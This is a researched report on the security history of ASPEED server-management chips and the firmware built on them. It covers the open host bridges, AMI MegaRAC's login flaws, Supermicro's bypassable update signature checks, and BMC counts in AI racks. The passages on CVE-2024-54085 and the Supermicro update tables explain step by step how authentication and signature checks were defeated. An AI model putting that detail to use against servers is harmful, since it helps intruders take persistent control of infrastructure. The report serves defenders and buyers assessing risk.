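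In the same thread, Stanley wrote that the current reference code had left the bridges open until this patch. He would have preferred to control them through the board's wiring, so that they could be open on development boards and closed on production boards, but the chips had no such setting. He tested the patch on emulated boards. Before the patch, the emulated AST2500 showed the LPC bridge, the graphics-card window and the debug port as open and X-DMA as unconfined; afterwards all four were closed or confined. Stanley had not checked how accurately the emulator reproduced the chip's starting state, but Weiss had also tried the patch on real hardware.

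Stanley applied the patch on 9 May 2022. OpenBMC had taken more than three years to make the safe setting the default in its newer boot loader, although the project included the people who had found the flaw.

The developers' word "backdoor" describes what the bridges allow. It shouldn't suggest that ASPEED hid them, since they were in the programming guide.

### Repairs that took years

Supermicro published a notice, *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities*, that named X10 and X11 products as affected and promised more information as fixes became available. In July 2026 the page still carried that promise and did not tell owners that fixes had been released much earlier. Thomas-Krenn lists an X10 firmware file dated 15 November 2019 with a higher version number than the fixed release, so owners of those boards could close the bridges within ten months of the disclosure.

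NetApp published a dated record of its progress, which shows how long the work can take. It issued its first notice on 14 March 2019 and its first fix in November. In February 2020, 13 months after the disclosure, it added three more models to its affected list. It released fixes for those in September 2020 and for another group of models in October. In November 2021, NetApp said it had no plans to fix the BMC in its SolidFire storage systems.

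Quanta repaired the flaw later and less visibly. *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown*, published in 2022 by the firmware-security company Eclypsium, describes tests on a QuantaGrid D52B server the company had bought. The server had an AST2500 and firmware based on AMI's. Eclypsium installed the newest firmware on Quanta's website and found the bridges open. Quanta had released that firmware without the fix on 23 April 2019, three months after the disclosure. Starting with root on the host, Eclypsium's researchers ran their own code on the BMC with full privileges.

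Eclypsium told Quanta about the flaw on 7 October 2021. Quanta later replied that it had fixed the firmware and would give it to customers privately but not publish it. Quanta's direct customers could repair their machines, but someone who bought one second-hand might have no way to get the update. Outsiders also couldn't check what the new firmware changed.

Servers sold under other brands may also have been exposed. Eclypsium's *QCT & Pantsdown* cites a 2018 assessment by the research firm Gartner that Quanta sold parts and complete servers through other server companies. An owner might not know that Quanta had built the server or that it contained Quanta's firmware. But Eclypsium tested only one model, and the update package it used covered only three related models, so its report doesn't show how many servers were still vulnerable.

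It is also unclear whether attackers have ever used the flaw. Eclypsium writes that exploits exist in the wild, but working exploit code can circulate without being used against a real server. As of August 2026, the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to OpenCVE's database entry *CVE-2019-6260* (2019). Its absence is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because few operators inspect their BMC's flash and an implant there could go unnoticed for years.

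### What the AST2600 changed

ASPEED did not correct the silicon until partway through the life of its next chip, the AST2600. It released revisions of that chip under the same name, labelled A1, A2 and A3. In the April 2022 discussion, Stanley explained that the bridges start closed in the silicon from revision A3. On A1 and A2, ASPEED's boot loader closes them every time the BMC starts.

In a Linux kernel change submitted in June 2021, *soc: aspeed: Re-enable FWH2AHB on AST2600*, Stanley wrote that "recent builds" of ASPEED's boot loader disabled these features, which implies that older builds did not. An early AST2600 could therefore start with open bridges if it used an old boot loader or one that the server maker had written itself. To rule this out, a buyer would need to know the chip's revision and boot loader as well as the model name on the specification sheet. Even Weiss, while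 writing the fix for the older chips, thought that AST2600s before A3 were still insecure, until Stanley corrected him.

The AST2600 can still give the host some access over PCIe. In June 2026, Linux developers discussed a proposed driver for the chip's management device. Layet (2026), in *soc: aspeed: Add BMC and host driver for PCIe BMC device*, wrote that a host could use the device to reach one IPMI channel, two virtual serial ports and a mailbox, each of which the BMC has to enable. The device can also share a region of the BMC's memory with the host, but the driver's second version left this out. Layet found another 64-kilobyte region that the chip's datasheet doesn't explain. It held the same default values repeated 256 times and appeared to do nothing.

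From revision A3, a server maker has to open a bridge before the host can use it. The older chips left the bridges open by default. Even with this change, firmware can still expose the BMC by mistake. The AST2600 also introduced secure boot, which can stop altered firmware from starting, though Eclypsium warns against treating it as a complete fix.

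## 2019 to 2025: Firmware code shared between server brands

Closing the bridges in ASPEED's chips protects a BMC from its own host, but not from flaws in the programs that handle administrators' requests over the network. A few firmware vendors, not ASPEED, write most of those programs. Each vendor sells much the same code to several competing server makers, so a single flaw can affect several brands.

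### What ASPEED supplies and what others add

ASPEED's reference code gets the chip running. Its boot loader sets up the memory and starts Linux, and its drivers let Linux operate the chip's circuits, such as the video compressor, the network ports and the channels to the host. The code also includes sample settings for ASPEED's own evaluation boards, and a server maker's engineers can copy and edit these settings for a new board.

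A BMC with only this code would start, but an administrator couldn't do much with it. The firmware vendor adds the user accounts, the web pages, the IPMI and Redfish services, the remote console and the program that installs updates. The server maker then adds the details of its board, such as which sensor belongs to which fan.

The firmware vendor therefore writes nearly all the code that listens on the network, and a flaw that lets a stranger log in is usually in the vendor's code. The reference code mostly determines how safely the chip starts and what the host can reach.

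The best-documented faults in ASPEED's reference code are unsafe defaults of that sort. The boot loader left X-DMA unconfined on the AST2400, and the code also left the older chips' bridges open until Stanley applied the 2022 patch. Firmware vendors that kept these defaults passed them on to their customers, regardless of what code they added on top. Vendors could override the defaults if they noticed them, but nobody has published how many did.

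### Who supplies the firmware

| Firmware | Supplier | Known users | BMC chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRAC | AMI | GIGABYTE, Asus and ASRock Rack; HPE for its Cray XD670; Lenovo and NetApp for some products | ASPEED, Winbond (later Nuvoton), Axiado |
| ATEN's firmware | ATEN | Supermicro, for its X9 to X11 generations | Nuvoton on X9, ASPEED from X10 |
| Avocent's firmware | Vertiv | Lenovo and GIGABYTE, for older machines | ASPEED |
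| OpenBMC | Open-source project | IBM, Meta and other cloud companies | ASPEED, Nuvoton, Axiado |
| iDRAC | Dell | Dell's PowerEdge servers | Nuvoton in the current generation |
| iLO | HPE | HPE's ProLiant servers | HPE's own |

AMI has more customers than any other commercial firmware vendor. iTnews' *Vulnerabilities in "lights out" server management firmware* names 15 companies that use AMI's MegaRAC firmware, including Huawei, Inspur, NVIDIA and Quanta. There is no good count of the servers that run it. Eclypsium's 2023 report on MegaRAC, *BMC&C*, mentions millions of devices in one place and hundreds of thousands of servers in another, without explaining either number.

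Lists of AMI's customers don't reliably show which servers use MegaRAC, because a company can be listed for a single product. Dell is on the iTnews list, but it said in 2025 that a flaw in MegaRAC did not affect its systems because they use iDRAC. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), which reported Dell's answer, names Supermicro as a MegaRAC user. But Fischer, in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, tells customers of the German server maker Thomas-Krenn that the same flaw does not affect Supermicro-based systems.

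Fischer is probably right. AMI's security notice of March 2025 covered two products. Supermicro's response, *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025), addresses only a flaw in Aptio V, AMI's start-up firmware for the host. Supermicro evidently buys AMI's host firmware for some boards and gets its BMC code elsewhere, which would explain why it is on the list.

Some brands also use different firmware in different product lines, so an owner has to look up the model to know which firmware a server runs. Network World reports that HPE's mainstream ProLiant servers use iLO, while products in its Cray and Apollo lines use MegaRAC. Lenovo's *AMI MegaRAC SP-X BMC Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists many ThinkServer machines, some storage products and several models for very large data centres, but only a few ThinkSystem models, such as the SR635 and SR655.

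### The Avocent flaws of 2019

In July 2019, Eclypsium described an early case involving two flaws in firmware from Vertiv, which had taken over Avocent's server-management products. The BMC installed updates without checking a signature, and a bug in the update program let an attacker run commands on the BMC. Eclypsium found the flaws on a Lenovo ThinkServer and then on GIGABYTE's servers. Smaller brands such as Acer and Penguin Computing also used GIGABYTE's boards, so the firmware passed through two other companies before it reached their customers.

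GIGABYTE now uses MegaRAC. It could change firmware vendors and keep buying ASPEED's chips, so the two purchases are separable in practice.

### A leak from one customer

In 2021 criminals attacked GIGABYTE with ransomware, and AMI's firmware code was among the material that leaked, according to IT Brew's *Remote-management chips in millions of machines have maximum severity vulnerabilities* (2023). Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022, when the files had been online for more than a year. The criminals had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, but Eclypsium's researchers got it by guessing its address from the names of the other parts. The researchers thought few people had read the code before them, but they began looking for flaws in case someone had.

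The criminals attacked one of AMI's customers, not AMI itself, and the break-in exposed code that was running in the servers of that customer's competitors.

The leak probably sped up the search but was not essential to it. Eclypsium points out that the published firmware files are not encrypted, so anyone can recover enough of the code from them to find the same flaws.

The first results, published in December 2022 and January 2023, included five flaws. One let an attacker run code through the Redfish service. Another was a default password for an account with full control of the BMC's Linux system. A third revealed which account names existed, a fourth let an attacker intercept password resets, and the fifth was that passwords were stored in a form that was too easy to crack. Eclypsium warned that such flaws could spread to dozens of vendors. It also said that hundreds or thousands of machines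 in one data centre were likely to share a flaw, because cloud companies standardise their hardware and firmware.

Eclypsium published two more MegaRAC flaws in July 2023. One was a development feature that accepted a program over Redfish and ran it with full privileges. It should have been off in finished products but was on by default, as ASPEED's bridges were. The other let an outsider bypass the login by posing as the server's own host. Together they let anyone who could reach the BMC over a network run code on it without a password. Eclypsium's researchers wrote code that did this in only hours.

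Makers took a long time to repair these flaws, and Lenovo's notice on three of the 2022 flaws gives some idea of why. It lists nine minimum firmware versions, depending on the product, and refers Lenovo's largest customers to their service representatives instead. Lenovo revised the list of products three times in six weeks. The French server maker Eviden took longer, issuing version 2.14 of a bulletin on MegaRAC flaws on 12 June 2025, two and a half years after the first reports (Eviden, 2025). By then the bulletin also covered dozens of later flaws.

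### CVE-2024-54085: how a request header replaced a password

The host can reach its BMC over a small internal network, which the BMC creates by presenting itself to the host as a USB network device. MegaRAC can let the host use Redfish over this link without a password. Alternatively, the host's start-up firmware can supply a password, if that firmware supports it. Access without a password is reasonable as long as the BMC can distinguish the host's requests from those that arrive over the outside network.

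MegaRAC made this distinction by reading a header, one of the lines of text that accompany a web request. The sender writes most headers, much as the sender of a letter writes the return address. That was the basis of the 2023 login flaw. AMI corrected it, and in late 2024 Eclypsium examined the correction and found another way past the login. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains the new flaw:

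1. The BMC's web server adds a header of its own to each request, giving the address at which the request arrived.
2. If the sender has already included a header with the same name, the web server keeps the sender's text and puts the real address after it.
3. MegaRAC's Redfish program reads this header only as far as the first colon. A sender who writes the internal address followed by a colon can therefore stop the program from reading the real one.
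4. The program finds the internal address in its list of trusted addresses. If the host link is on and allows access without a password, the program skips the login.

The intruder needs to know the internal address, which was easy to obtain. Researchers found the same one on several BMCs, according to *AMI BMC Flaw*, which Lee wrote for the security company Greenbone. The intruder can then use Redfish to create an administrator account and log in with it as a legitimate administrator would.

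Eclypsium's evidence was strongest for HPE's Cray XD670, a server for AI and high-performance computing. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in two firmware versions on a physical machine and in an emulator, and in the newest version, 1.17, in the emulator. It tested an Asus server's firmware only in an emulator, and for ASRock Rack it only analysed the code. It could not determine whether AMI's 2023 fix had been incomplete or a later change had reintroduced the flaw.

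To exploit the flaw, an attacker only has to reach the BMC over a network, whereas exploiting ASPEED's open bridges requires root on the host. Eclypsium rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for a BMC on the public internet and 9.6 for one reachable only from a neighbouring network. A search of the internet showed roughly 1,000 exposed BMCs that might be vulnerable. That is a small share of the installed base, but it leaves out machines that an intruder could reach from inside a company's network. Some owners may not know that their BMCs are reachable. heise's *Attacks on remote maintenance weak points in servers from HPE, Lenovo* notes that default settings can put a BMC on the sockets meant for the server's ordinary traffic.

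### The patch's route to the servers

AMI couldn't send its correction directly to server owners, because it sells code that each server maker adapts and builds into firmware for a particular board. Firmware for another board would have the wrong settings for sensors, fans and power circuits, and a BMC that checks signatures normally accepts only files signed by the server's maker. Each maker therefore had to build and test its own corrected firmware for every affected product line, and operators had to take servers out of service to install it.

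| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from AMI's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Date on HPE's corrected firmware | 41 before |
| 11 March | AMI and HPE publish their notices | 0 |
| 18 March | Eclypsium publishes a working attack | 7 |
| 17 April | Lenovo releases its patch, by one account | 37 |
| 23 April | Asus announces patches for four motherboards | 43 |
| 25 April | GIGABYTE lists its corrected versions | 45 |
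| 25 June | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal agencies | 127 |
| 30 July | NetApp releases its patch | 141 |

AMI took longer over its part of the work than most makers took over theirs. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the flaw's official record, dates AMI's number for the flaw to 28 November 2024, 103 days before the public notice. At least one maker, HPE, seems to have used that time. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025), a second-hand summary, dates HPE's corrected firmware to 29 January 2025. If that date is right, HPE had AMI's change at least 41 days before the public notice.

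The dates for individual makers are less certain than the table suggests. Network World dates HPE's patch to 20 March, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) reported HPE's notice as published on 11 March, with the corrected version number. Network World gives 17 April for Lenovo, but The Hacker News (2025) reported in March that Lenovo had already released updates, and Lee wrote the same on 1 April. Lenovo may have patched some products earlier than others.

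Asus made its announcement on 23 April (Toulas, 2025), but the files are dated 12 to 28 March, so it may have finished its work weeks earlier. Network World couldn't establish when Asus had put the files online.

GIGABYTE's notice *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists 13.06.01 as the first safe firmware version for boards with the AST2600. But an earlier notice, *Firmware Update for Security Vulnerabilities Associated with AMI MegaRAC BMC Software* (2024), dated September 2024, recommends the higher version 13.06.05 for the same chip. Unless GIGABYTE edited the older notice later, some of its customers had safe firmware months before they could have heard of the flaw.

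NetApp was the slowest of the companies in the table, partly because it first had to find out which of its products had the flaw. NetApp (2025) published its first notice on 28 March and revised its lists of affected and unaffected products four times in April. Some of its StorageGRID storage appliances were vulnerable, while others in the same family ran MegaRAC versions without the flaw. On 15 May NetApp decided not to fix several older servers, and on 30 July it released the patch for the vulnerable appliances.

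CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation, 99 days after Eclypsium published a working attack. Federal agencies had until 16 July to act, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. NetApp didn't release a patch for its vulnerable appliances until two weeks after that deadline. Until then, any agency using one had to follow NetApp's interim advice, which was to unplug the BMC's network cable or restrict access with a firewall, or else stop using the appliance.

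Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls this the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. An earlier attack on a BMC, the iLOBleed implant, had come to light in 2021. CISA published no details about the attackers, their victims or the number of machines involved, so it is impossible to tell whether the victims had ignored an available patch or were still waiting for one. Makers record when they release firmware, but almost nobody records when customers install it, so the time operators took is the least documented part of the delay.

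### What the shared chip contributed

AMI defines the affected products by MegaRAC version (12.0 up to but not including 12.7, and 13.0 up to but not including 13.5) and names no chip. The faulty program compares pieces of text, and the comparison doesn't depend on ASPEED's circuits. Eclypsium wrote that, to its knowledge, the flaw affected only AMI's BMC software.

Comparing servers leads to the same conclusion. HPE had to patch the Cray XD670 but not the ProLiant servers that run iLO, so the brand was not the cause. The ProLiant servers also have a different chip, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chip from that of the firmware. Supermicro and GIGABYTE are a better comparison because both build servers with the AST2600, and only GIGABYTE's needed the patch. Among NetApp's StorageGRID appliances, the need for the patch depended on the MegaRAC version.

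No published test covers a server that runs an affected version of MegaRAC on a chip from a company other than ASPEED. Axiado's module can run MegaRAC, and it would presumably have the flaw if its version fell in AMI's range of affected versions.

Owners could still easily blame ASPEED, because GIGABYTE sorts its patches by chip. Its notice has three entries for boards with the AST2500 and one for boards with the AST2600. Owners can use the chip's name to find the right file, but not to tell where the mistake was. The September 2024 notice is even more confusing, because it lists eight flaws under AMI's name and gives the AST2600 as the affected chip, but only one of them, CVE-2023-3043, is in AMI's own code. The others are in open-source components such as the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the download tool curl. OpenBMC also builds on Linux and many of the same components,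 so a buyer who switched from AMI to OpenBMC could still need some of the same fixes.

ASPEED's dominance made it easier for AMI's mistake to spread. Once AMI has written and tested MegaRAC for the AST2600, it can offer the product to every maker that uses that chip. GIGABYTE needed only four builds to cover all its affected servers and motherboards. If server makers had split their orders among five unrelated BMC chips, AMI would have had to adapt and test its firmware for each one, and some makers might have used another vendor's firmware or written their own.

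This may not have made much difference, though it is hard to judge. AMI sold MegaRAC for Winbond's chip before ASPEED dominated the market, and has since adapted it for Axiado's. Linux hides most of the differences between chips from programs like the Redfish service, so adapting the firmware to a new chip mainly means replacing drivers. The faulty login check would have moved to the new chip unchanged. In a more varied chip market, somewhat fewer servers would probably have had this flaw, but it would still have spread across brands.

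A buyer who wants to avoid a shared weakness therefore has to check the chip and the firmware separately. An order split between GIGABYTE, Asus and HPE's Cray XD670 would have AMI's login check in all the servers. If the order were split between GIGABYTE and Supermicro, the two halves would not share that check, but they could have the same ASPEED chip. A split between GIGABYTE and Dell PowerEdge would avoid sharing either, since Dell uses Nuvoton's chip with its own iDRAC firmware.

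Supermicro's separate firmware was not affected by CVE-2024-54085, but it had flaws of its own. Supermicro disclosed some in January 2025, including one that let an attacker get altered firmware past the BMC's signature check.

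## 2019 to 2026: Signature checks built into the chip, and how Supermicro's were bypassed

The Supermicro flaw of January 2025 was in a signature check, a BMC's main defence against altered firmware. To sign firmware, a server maker computes a digest, a short number that changes if any byte of the firmware changes. It then uses a private key to produce a signature for that digest. The BMC holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. If an intruder alters the firmware, the signature no longer matches the digest.

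The signature check on ASPEED's older chips was part of the firmware, so an intruder who got past it once could remove it. The AST2600 can make its first check in the silicon, where firmware updates can't change it. Supermicro uses the AST2600, but researchers published ways to bypass Supermicro's signature checks in January 2025, September 2025 and January 2026.

### From one-time memory to Linux

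Each AST2600 contains a small one-time memory, whose bits a server maker can write but never erase. It holds settings, keys and user data, according to documentation by ASPEED engineer Kane Chen. Some of the settings turn off chip features, including debug interfaces and the X-DMA engine involved in the 2019 flaw, as OpenBMC's boot-loader code shows.

Secure boot starts from the keys in this memory. An IBM engineer, Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, designed the sequence for OpenBMC, and IBM went on to use it in a Power10 server:

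1. The chip runs a boot program from read-only memory (ROM). This program copies a small first-stage boot loader from flash into memory inside the chip and checks its signature against the public keys in one-time memory.
2. The first-stage loader contains another public key, which it uses to check the full boot loader.
3. The full boot loader checks the Linux kernel, the start-up file system and the device tree, and then starts Linux.

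Each stage runs only if its signature is valid. If a check fails, the BMC should fall back to a backup copy of the firmware.

ASPEED's ROM makes only the first of these checks. Boot loaders built by the server maker perform the others, so the maker decides how far the chain extends. The maker also has to turn on secure boot through a setting in one-time-programmable memory, and some makers don't. In *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), the firmware-security company Binarly describes using a hand-held programmer to rewrite the flash on a Supermicro X12STL-F board with an AST2600. The BMC ran the untrusted firmware, so secure boot was evidently off.

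Software support for the chip's signature checks also took years. ASPEED first wrote its own code for the later boot stages, but by August 2022 OpenBMC's records described that "proprietary" chain as abandoned. ASPEED had switched to the standard features of U-Boot, an open-source boot loader, partly influenced by Engel's design. OpenBMC could not sign a first-stage loader for the AST2600 until 2023, four years after the chip's release.

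### Who holds the keys

The server maker creates the keys and writes the public ones into each chip during manufacturing. ASPEED never needs the private keys. If a government ordered ASPEED to sign altered firmware for an IBM server, ASPEED could not comply, because only IBM could produce a valid signature.

A server maker still has to trust ASPEED's ROM program and the circuits around it. If the program had a mistake, or secretly accepted a second key, the maker couldn't protect itself by handling its own keys carefully, and no update could fix the program. Outsiders can't easily examine this part of the chip. When Binarly and Supermicro disagreed in 2024 about what one board checked at start-up, Binarly couldn't settle the question without the contents of the ROM and the one-time memory.

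The server's owner normally controls none of the keys. Engel's design includes an option that lets the owner set a jumper on the board to replace the key for the full boot loader and everything after it. The maker still controls the first-stage loader's keys. The option also requires a TPM, a security chip that records what the BMC started and which keys it used, so the owner can check whether someone else has changed them.

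Makers can mishandle keys in ways that no chip would prevent. The mailing-list thread *Create AST2600 OTP image* points out that OpenBMC's public source code includes a sample private key for the AST2600. Developers need such a key for testing, but if a maker left the matching public key in its finished products, anyone could sign firmware that those products would accept.

Supermicro made a milder version of this mistake. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) examines firmware for the R12SPD-R, another board with an AST2600. Each boot loader accepted a signature from any of several keys, including a Supermicro key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Anyone with that key's private half could sign a full boot loader, a kernel and a file system that the BMC would accept at start-up. Binarly found no sign that the private half had leaked.

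For a few other boards, including the X12DGU, Supermicro had signed even the first-stage loader with the test key. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* says this may mean that the key is in those boards' one-time memory. The chip lets a maker retire a key stored there, but once secure boot is on, it can retire only keys numbered below the one in use, according to an explanation in OpenBMC's change records. A maker therefore has to install a replacement key and start the BMC with it before retiring the old one.

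Supermicro rejected the report in July 2024. It said that the BMC verifies the whole firmware image with a production key before the test key is used, and that the company strictly controls access to the test key. Within 15 months, Binarly showed how to bypass a whole-image check on the X13SEM-F, whose firmware still included the test key.

### The network adapter's access to protected memory

Secure boot checks firmware before it runs. The AST2600 also has TrustZone, an Arm feature that protects the chip afterwards by dividing its software into a Secure and a Non-Secure world. Non-Secure programs can't access memory reserved for Secure ones. A server maker can put programs exposed to the network in the Non-Secure world, and power management or signature checks in the Secure one.

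Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues at ETH Zurich looked for gaps in this separation in *Sockeye* (2026). They transcribed the security-related parts of the manuals for eight chips into a formal language. Software then searched each description for a sequence of steps that would break a stated rule, such as "Non-Secure code cannot change Secure memory". The AST2600 description was about 2,500 lines long, and searching it took nine minutes.

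It found a problem with the chip's network adapter, which reads and writes memory directly at addresses supplied by its driver. The AST2600 always treats the adapter as a Secure device. If the driver runs in the Non-Secure world, an intruder in that world can use the adapter to read and write protected memory.

Fiedler and colleagues call this a breach of least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the access it needs, and not an exploit in itself. A server maker can avoid it by running the driver in the Secure world, but this would put a network driver, which handles data from unknown senders, beside the programs that most need protection. Fiedler and colleagues tested this configuration in their model but did not produce a general proof for it, although they did for configurations of three other chips.

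The result depends on the manual being right. For the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, the same method predicted a similar hole, but a test on a real board showed that the attempt had no effect and the manual was wrong. The study reports no such test on an AST2600. The only new vulnerability it found was in a Marvell processor.

### An update file with its own list of what to check

The flaws in Supermicro's firmware were in the check that the BMC makes when an administrator uploads new firmware. Binarly's *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes this check. The BMC took a public key from its current firmware and a signature from the uploaded file. It read a table in the file that listed each firmware region's position and size and, on some boards, marked which regions Supermicro had signed. The BMC joined the signed regions end to end, computed their digest and used the key to check it against the signature.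 If they matched, it wrote the file to flash.

The BMC wrongly took the table of parts to hash from the same file it was checking. Suppose a genuine file contains a boot loader A, a kernel B and a file system C, and Supermicro has signed the digest of all three joined together, H(A‖B‖C). An attacker copies B into an unused part of the file, writes a malicious kernel X where B used to be, and edits the table to list A, the copy of B, and C. The BMC computes H(A‖B‖C) as before, and the signature matches. At the next start, it loads the kernel from the usual place and runs X, which the digest did not cover.

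The genuine table is one of the signed regions, so the attacker also has to keep a copy of it so that the digest still matches, while making the BMC read the fake one. On many boards, the BMC searched the file for a marker and used the first table it found, so the attacker only had to put the fake table ahead of the genuine one.

According to Supermicro, Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237. He also found two places where the same code copied too much data from an uploaded file and could overwrite the BMC's memory. Binarly later demonstrated CVE-2024-10237 in an emulator by putting its own small file system where the BMC expected the genuine one and moving the genuine one into 2.6 megabytes of unused space. The emulated BMC accepted the altered file and ran Binarly's program. A scan of Binarly's firmware collection found hundreds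 of Supermicro products with at least one of the three flaws.

CVE-2024-10237 was a flaw in Supermicro's firmware, not in the ASPEED chip. Supermicro's list of affected boards includes many X11 models, which have older ASPEED chips, as well as X12, X13 and X14 models with the AST2600. The X12STL-F also has an AST2600 but was immune to this attack because its firmware used a fixed list of regions and ignored any list in the file.

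### A year of incomplete fixes

Supermicro's first fix restricted where regions could be and which ones could count as signed. Ivanov bypassed it and found a related flaw in the X13SEM-F, whose firmware used a different kind of table. Supermicro fixed both problems, but *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) described how to bypass those fixes too.

| Flaw | Made public | What the BMC required of the table | How an altered file got through |
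|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | Nothing that limited how regions could move | A fake table listed the genuine regions at new positions |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Approved positions, and approved regions marked as signed | One approved entry covered copies of all the genuine regions, and the attacker replaced the real boot loader |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | A fixed position in the file | The table listed the kernel in three pieces, one of them moved elsewhere |
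| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | A fixed position, and an entry covering that position | A one-byte entry covered it and was marked as unsigned |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | A fixed position, and an entry covering that position | A one-byte entry covered it, and the rest of the genuine table was elsewhere |

CVE-2025-12007 let an attacker bypass the new requirements. The BMC included only the first byte of the fake table in the digest, so only that byte had to match the genuine table. The attacker could change nearly everything else but had to adjust two bytes to satisfy a simple checksum, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. The fix for CVE-2025-7937 had removed the restrictions that Supermicro added for CVE-2024-10237, which made the next attack easier.

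Until January 2026, Supermicro kept adding conditions without making sure that the table the BMC read was also the table in the digest. The fix for CVE-2025-12006 requires the table to be at one position, have its full size and count as signed, so any change to the table the BMC reads now changes the digest. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro instead allowed regions to start at only two positions, so an attacker can't rearrange anything important. Ivanov reviewed the code for both fixes and concluded that they resolved the flaws.

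He cautioned that Supermicro still used the same signing keys, so its older, vulnerable firmware still had valid signatures. The BMC refused to install that firmware only because its regions were at positions the new code didn't allow. Supermicro warns that some boards need a transitional version before the fixed one. This is probably because the layout changed.

The other reservation is that Supermicro put the X13SEM-F's new restrictions in an ordinary Linux library, where an intruder with root on the BMC could bypass them. It had kept the signature check in OP-TEE, a small operating system separate from the BMC's Linux. An intruder might be able to get root. According to Supermicro, researchers at the cloud company CoreWeave found a flaw in some of its boards that could let a BMC administrator run commands on the underlying system. Even OP-TEE might not be safe from such an intruder if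 the board's network driver runs in the Non-Secure world, although neither Ivanov nor Fiedler and colleagues tried that attack.

All these attacks require administrator access, unless the attacker can trick an administrator into installing the altered file. Supermicro therefore scores the September 2025 flaws 7.2 out of 10, well below AMI's login flaw. An intruder with a stolen password can already control the server, but altered firmware would preserve that control even after the owner changes the password. No attack using these flaws is publicly known. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record for CVE-2025-12006, includes a CISA assessment from January 2026 that lists no exploitation.

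### Where the silicon's protection ended

Supermicro advertised the X13SEM-F as having a root of trust, so an altered kernel should have failed at the next start even if it got past the update check. Ivanov changed 512 bytes of the kernel, installed the modified firmware on a real board and watched the start-up messages through its debugging pins. The altered kernel ran because the board checked only its boot loaders at start-up.

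The AST2600's ROM worked as designed and verified the first-stage loader, which Ivanov had not changed in this attack. Supermicro's code should then have continued the chain of verification to the kernel, as step 3 of Engel's design does. Even a sound hardware check protects only the code that the server maker's firmware submits to it, directly or through the next stage.

A server's maker and management chip don't show how much of its firmware is checked. All three boards are from Supermicro and use the AST2600. On the R12SPD-R, Supermicro's full boot loader checks the kernel and file systems, so it should have rejected a kernel altered in this way. On the X12STL-F, secure boot was off. To find out what a particular server checks, a buyer would have to examine its boot loaders and the settings in its one-time memory, or install a deliberately altered image and see whether it runs.

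Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told SecurityWeek that the findings show "how fragile firmware validation can be, even with supposed hardware-backed security". That is a fair description of Supermicro's boards, but secure boot on the AST2600 still has value, because these attacks bypassed the ROM check without breaking it. Binarly advises owners to turn the feature on where they can.

### A separate guard chip and the AST2700

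ASPEED also sells the AST1060, a separate chip that checks the BMC from outside and protects firmware both at start-up and while the server is running. According to Quartr, it complies with NIST SP 800-193, a US government guideline on protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting damage and restoring a good copy. Chips of this type typically sit between the flash memory and the processors that use it, and can verify the firmware before the BMC starts and block forbidden writes afterwards.

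Such a chip could have stopped the altered kernel on the X13SEM-F if its own list of regions had included the kernel and had come from a source the attacker couldn't edit. It would not reduce dependence on ASPEED, which would supply both it and the BMC. Its firmware may become easier to inspect, however. OpenPRoT's *Add AST10x0 OTP peripheral driver* adds support for the one-time programmable memory in this family of chips to an open-source firmware project, and ASPEED (2026) announced in August that it would present the OpenPRoT architecture at an industry summit.

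ASPEED's next BMC chip, the AST2700, has four Arm Cortex-A35 cores and two smaller ones, and adds Caliptra, according to ServeTheHome. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own silicon. Outsiders can check the public design for mistakes, which they can't do with the AST2600's private ROM. Buyers would still have to trust ASPEED and its foundry to make chips that match the design.

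CybersecAsia reported from the Computex trade fair in 2026 that ASPEED was using Caliptra 2.x in the AST2700 and in a new guard chip, the AST1080. Supermicro's experience is a good reason to doubt CybersecAsia's description of the result as "unbreachable". Caliptra can make the start of the chain more trustworthy, but a server maker could still write a boot loader that doesn't check the kernel, or an update program that takes its list of regions from the uploaded file.

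Few servers are likely to have the AST2700 yet. In November 2024, ASPEED expected production to ramp up in 2026, according to the Taipei Times. In June 2026, Lin expected shipments to rise rapidly in 2027, the Central News Agency reported. This suggests that ASPEED had begun shipping the chip, but not in large numbers, and no published figure confirms volume production since then.

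## 2023 to 2026: AI racks multiply the chips and strain their supply

An ordinary server usually has one BMC, but NVIDIA's recent AI systems have dozens in a single rack. In May 2025, ASPEED told the Taipei Times that a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 NVIDIA GPUs, typically has 71 BMCs. Racks built around the H100, a GPU from two generations earlier, had 15.

Part of this growth comes from packing more GPUs into each rack. Dense air-cooled H100 racks typically support about 40 kilowatts (Patel, Chu and Tseng, *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, 2024), enough for about four eight-GPU servers, so ASPEED's 15 BMCs probably served about 32 GPUs. On that estimate, the number of BMCs per GPU roughly doubled, from 0.5 to 1, while the number per rack rose almost fivefold.

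### The controllers in a 72-GPU rack

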